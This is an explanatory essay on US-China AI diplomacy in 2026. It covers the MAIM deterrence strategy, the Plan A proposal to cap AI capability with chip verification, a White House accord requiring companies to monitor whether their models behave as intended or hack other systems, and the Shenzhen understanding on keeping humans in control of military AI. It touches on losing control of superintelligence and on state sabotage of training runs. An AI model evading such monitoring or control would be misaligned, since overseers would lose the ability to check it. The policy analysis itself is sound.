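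#### What happened with AI

The United States was also ahead in AI in 2024, but its lead evidently wasn't enough to bring about more than a little progress when American and Chinese officials held their first official AI dialogue, in Geneva. Singer (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

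Singer instead attributes the better prospects in 2026 to China beginning to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for them, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results resembled his company's. If Singer is right, the talks are due more to China's changed view of the danger than to the size of the American lead. Bessent may still be right that a country that is behind has more reason to ask for talks.

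But a lead can also make the leader less willing to cooperate. After Xi's visit in September, Trump said the United States was ahead by at least a year, and perhaps by a year and a half or two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. Bessent credits this lead with getting China to negotiate, but it was also Trump's reason for offering China little in the talks.

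Measures that preserve a lead can also make a deal harder to reach. Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if verification comes to depend on chips. One idea for verification is to build chips that can report how they are being used. This would work much less well if China ran its AI on domestic chips that American inspectors knew little about.

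### How a lead can provoke sabotage

A government that fears being left behind can race, hold back, or try to stop its rival. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) built a strategy around the third option in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals have two reasons to fear any country close to superintelligence: it may be able to dominate them if it succeeds, and it may cause a catastrophe for everyone if it loses control of the system. Rivals would therefore do better to interfere before the project is finished. They could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and attack power stations or data centres as a last resort.

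Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side knows the other could wreck its bid for dominance, so neither should make one. They want governments to keep the situation stable by making clear which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see enough to be reassured. Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite attack.

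The first payoff table gives a rough idea of when sabotage would be worthwhile. B gets 9 points if A races alone and 45 if the two are level, so B would gain 36 points by bringing A back level with it. If B would lose 20 points to retaliation, sabotage is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 56 percent. B would also accept worse odds if it thought A's lead was about to become permanent, because it would then lose even more by waiting.

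Critics have focused on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned it soon after the strategy appeared. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone could see, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first, based on what it believes is happening inside a rival's laboratory. The rival may doubt that anyone would risk a war over a training run, and the state making the threat may not trust its own intelligence reports.

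Spies can see construction sites and power lines, but a better training method leaves few traces. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, calls this an observability problem. A government could attack a harmless project by mistake or overlook the dangerous one. If AI research speeds up a great deal, it might also have only weeks to decide.

The warning from Hendrycks and his co-authors still matters if deterrence is imperfect, because even a modest chance of sabotage lowers the value of racing. It also makes openness useful to the leader, since a rival that can see there is no secret bid for superintelligence has less reason to attack. But the threat of sabotage is much less useful as a long-term basis for peace, because a false alarm could set off the attacks that the threat is supposed to prevent.

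Wang has since become chief AI officer at Meta, which is competing to build the technology. On 22 November he wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed proposal so far for a US-China agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised its aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the group's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the agreement. The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. Its authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it will happen, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Friedman reports that their individual estimates for Plan A range from 3 to 15 percent.

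The two governments would set a common ceiling on how capable AI systems may be and raise it together. Existing companies would keep training and selling models below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s, both countries would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. They would go further only when they were confident they could do so safely, however long that took.

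#### What each side gives up

Both countries would have to publish their AI research, let foreign inspectors into their data centres and stop trying to reach superintelligence first. The other sacrifices differ:

- *The United States would give up its lead.* Openness and a shared ceiling would let Chinese companies catch up, and Kokotajlo counts this as an advantage because it prevents a few companies or one president from controlling all the most capable AI.
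- *China would give up its chance of overtaking the United States.* It would also have to declare its chips, including any it had obtained by getting around American export controls.

Both would also put their newest data centres where the other could destroy them. Friedman describes Chinese centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. This is meant to make the agreement reversible. After ten years of growth, the world would have far more computing power, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would go much faster than the old one. Destroying the centres built since the deal would return both sides to roughly where they began.

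#### How the checking would work

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how the countries could check on each other without trusting each other:

1. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory to a licensed data centre.
2. The countries would then find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a whole power station produces, and sales records could help trace the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of them.
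3. Both new and existing chips would go to sites where each side could install monitoring devices and send auditors. The devices need another one or two years of development.
4. A cheat could hide the remaining 1.5 percent. The group calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, plus roughly 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. That is small compared with what companies spend on AI.

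Inspecting chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If researchers found a way to train dangerous AI on the computers in an ordinary university, counting the chips in giant data centres would no longer protect anyone. The plan tries to slow this progress by regulating research on algorithms and making that research public. Ideas are harder to inspect than chips, so this part of the plan deserves less confidence.

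Friedman adds that the countries would still have to trust the declared totals, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. The project's own review found that much of the essential technical work had not started or was behind schedule. This makes a complete system within about three years look optimistic, though it doesn't make verification impossible.

#### The main objection

Friedman's most important objection is about power, and better inspection wouldn't resolve it. The terms that might persuade China to sign, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the United States kept a decisive lead, Beijing would have little reason to sign. Friedman also argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger from AI and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international system that exposed military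 research and limited the Party's power.

Astral Codex Ten argues the other side, saying that an enforced tie would be an improvement for China because it is losing the race, and that both governments would be frightened by then. In the earlier example, the countries had no deal to make at a 10 percent risk of disaster if both were too confident, but they had 39 points to bargain over at 40 percent. Friedman's objection is therefore strong as long as leaders think the danger is small, but it would be much weaker if both governments came to think disaster was fairly likely, as Plan A assumes they will.

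An agreement would also have to last. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates about a 48 percent chance that one would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START agreements on nuclear weapons held for decades before Russia and the United States let the last one expire in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

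The exposed data centres are meant to discourage either side from leaving the deal, but they might give a country that expected the deal to fail a reason to seize or destroy the other's centres first. Nuclear deterrence is more stable partly because submarines, unlike a data centre in Mongolia, can stay hidden and survive a first strike.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that supply them. The commenter estimated that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, so the end of a deal wouldn't immediately restart the race. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The drawback is that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be worth far more in a world where nobody else had many.

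Friedman would rather start small, with limited inspections, crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular dangers and concessions each side can take back. Kokotajlo has moved somewhat in this direction and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because slowing American research would slow the Chinese research that builds on it. Amodei's three stages follow the same order.

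### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The diplomacy of 2026 has been much closer to Friedman's small steps than to Plan A.

In Beijing in May, the two delegations discussed a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Because the threat was a shared one, neither side had to give up anything that mattered to its position against the other. But Bessent described something less than a joint effort. According to Lawder, he said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "then roll those out to the world".

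In Washington in September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

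The White House quickly said it had conceded little. As Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 2 October, less than a week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had also turned down joint safety work.

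**29 September, the White House accord.** Trump's alternative was a voluntary agreement with American companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. Hindustan Times reported that the one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including checks that they don't hack other systems;
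- an internal team that tests whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Gan doubts it will slow the race because its reported terms don't limit how fast companies may develop AI. They also don't name a level of danger at which companies must stop, or penalise a company that ignores an auditor. The accord doesn't bind any Chinese company, so it can't reassure American or Chinese firms that are worried about the other country.

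Its outside auditors could still be useful later, because a government can't offer to let a rival check its companies' safeguards until somebody at home can check them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually become law.

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, Bessent said the talks would cover ways of testing advanced models, human control and a direct line for serious incidents, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. The main result also came from Bessent, who said the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

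VOA found that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has said what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement would be enough or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's account is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate better about AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control.

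Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more military activity but commits the two sides to less on paper. Each side would probably want to follow it anyway, since generals gain little from a machine that can start a war by itself. Commanders might be more tempted to break it during a fast-moving battle.

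The competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its chip rules, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply. That effort fits Ding's worry about verification, since inspectors could more easily monitor chips that both sides understood.

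### Which conditions now hold

The two governments are talking regularly, which they were not doing after the 2024 Geneva meeting. They agree that they share some dangers, at least those from criminals, terrorists or an accidental war. These conditions are enough for a hotline and for exchanging advice on testing.

Xi and Trump don't yet agree on how dangerous advanced AI is in itself. Xi speaks of keeping it under human control, while Trump, in Shenzhen, described superintelligence as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA. A difference like that can prevent restraint even if one side is ready for it. Suppose China puts the risk of disaster at 40 percent and the United States puts it at 10. The United States will then race whatever China does. China would have preferred that both hold back, but it will race too, because it expects 30 points from racing and only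 6 from holding back alone.

Verification is also missing. The incident channel depends on each government choosing to report its own failures, and nobody has the right to inspect a laboratory or data centre in the other country. American companies have accepted outside auditors in principle, but the devices that could monitor a data centre without exposing its secrets aren't ready.

There is also no division of the gains that both sides would accept. Trump wants to keep the whole American lead, and China objects to the controls that help preserve it. He also estimates that lead at well above most careful measurements. If he overestimates what the United States would win by racing, he will ask for more than China has any reason to give.

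The next chance to improve on this is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the two leaders expect to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could at least agree on what counts as an AI incident and how soon each government must report one, which would not require either country to give up any lead it has.
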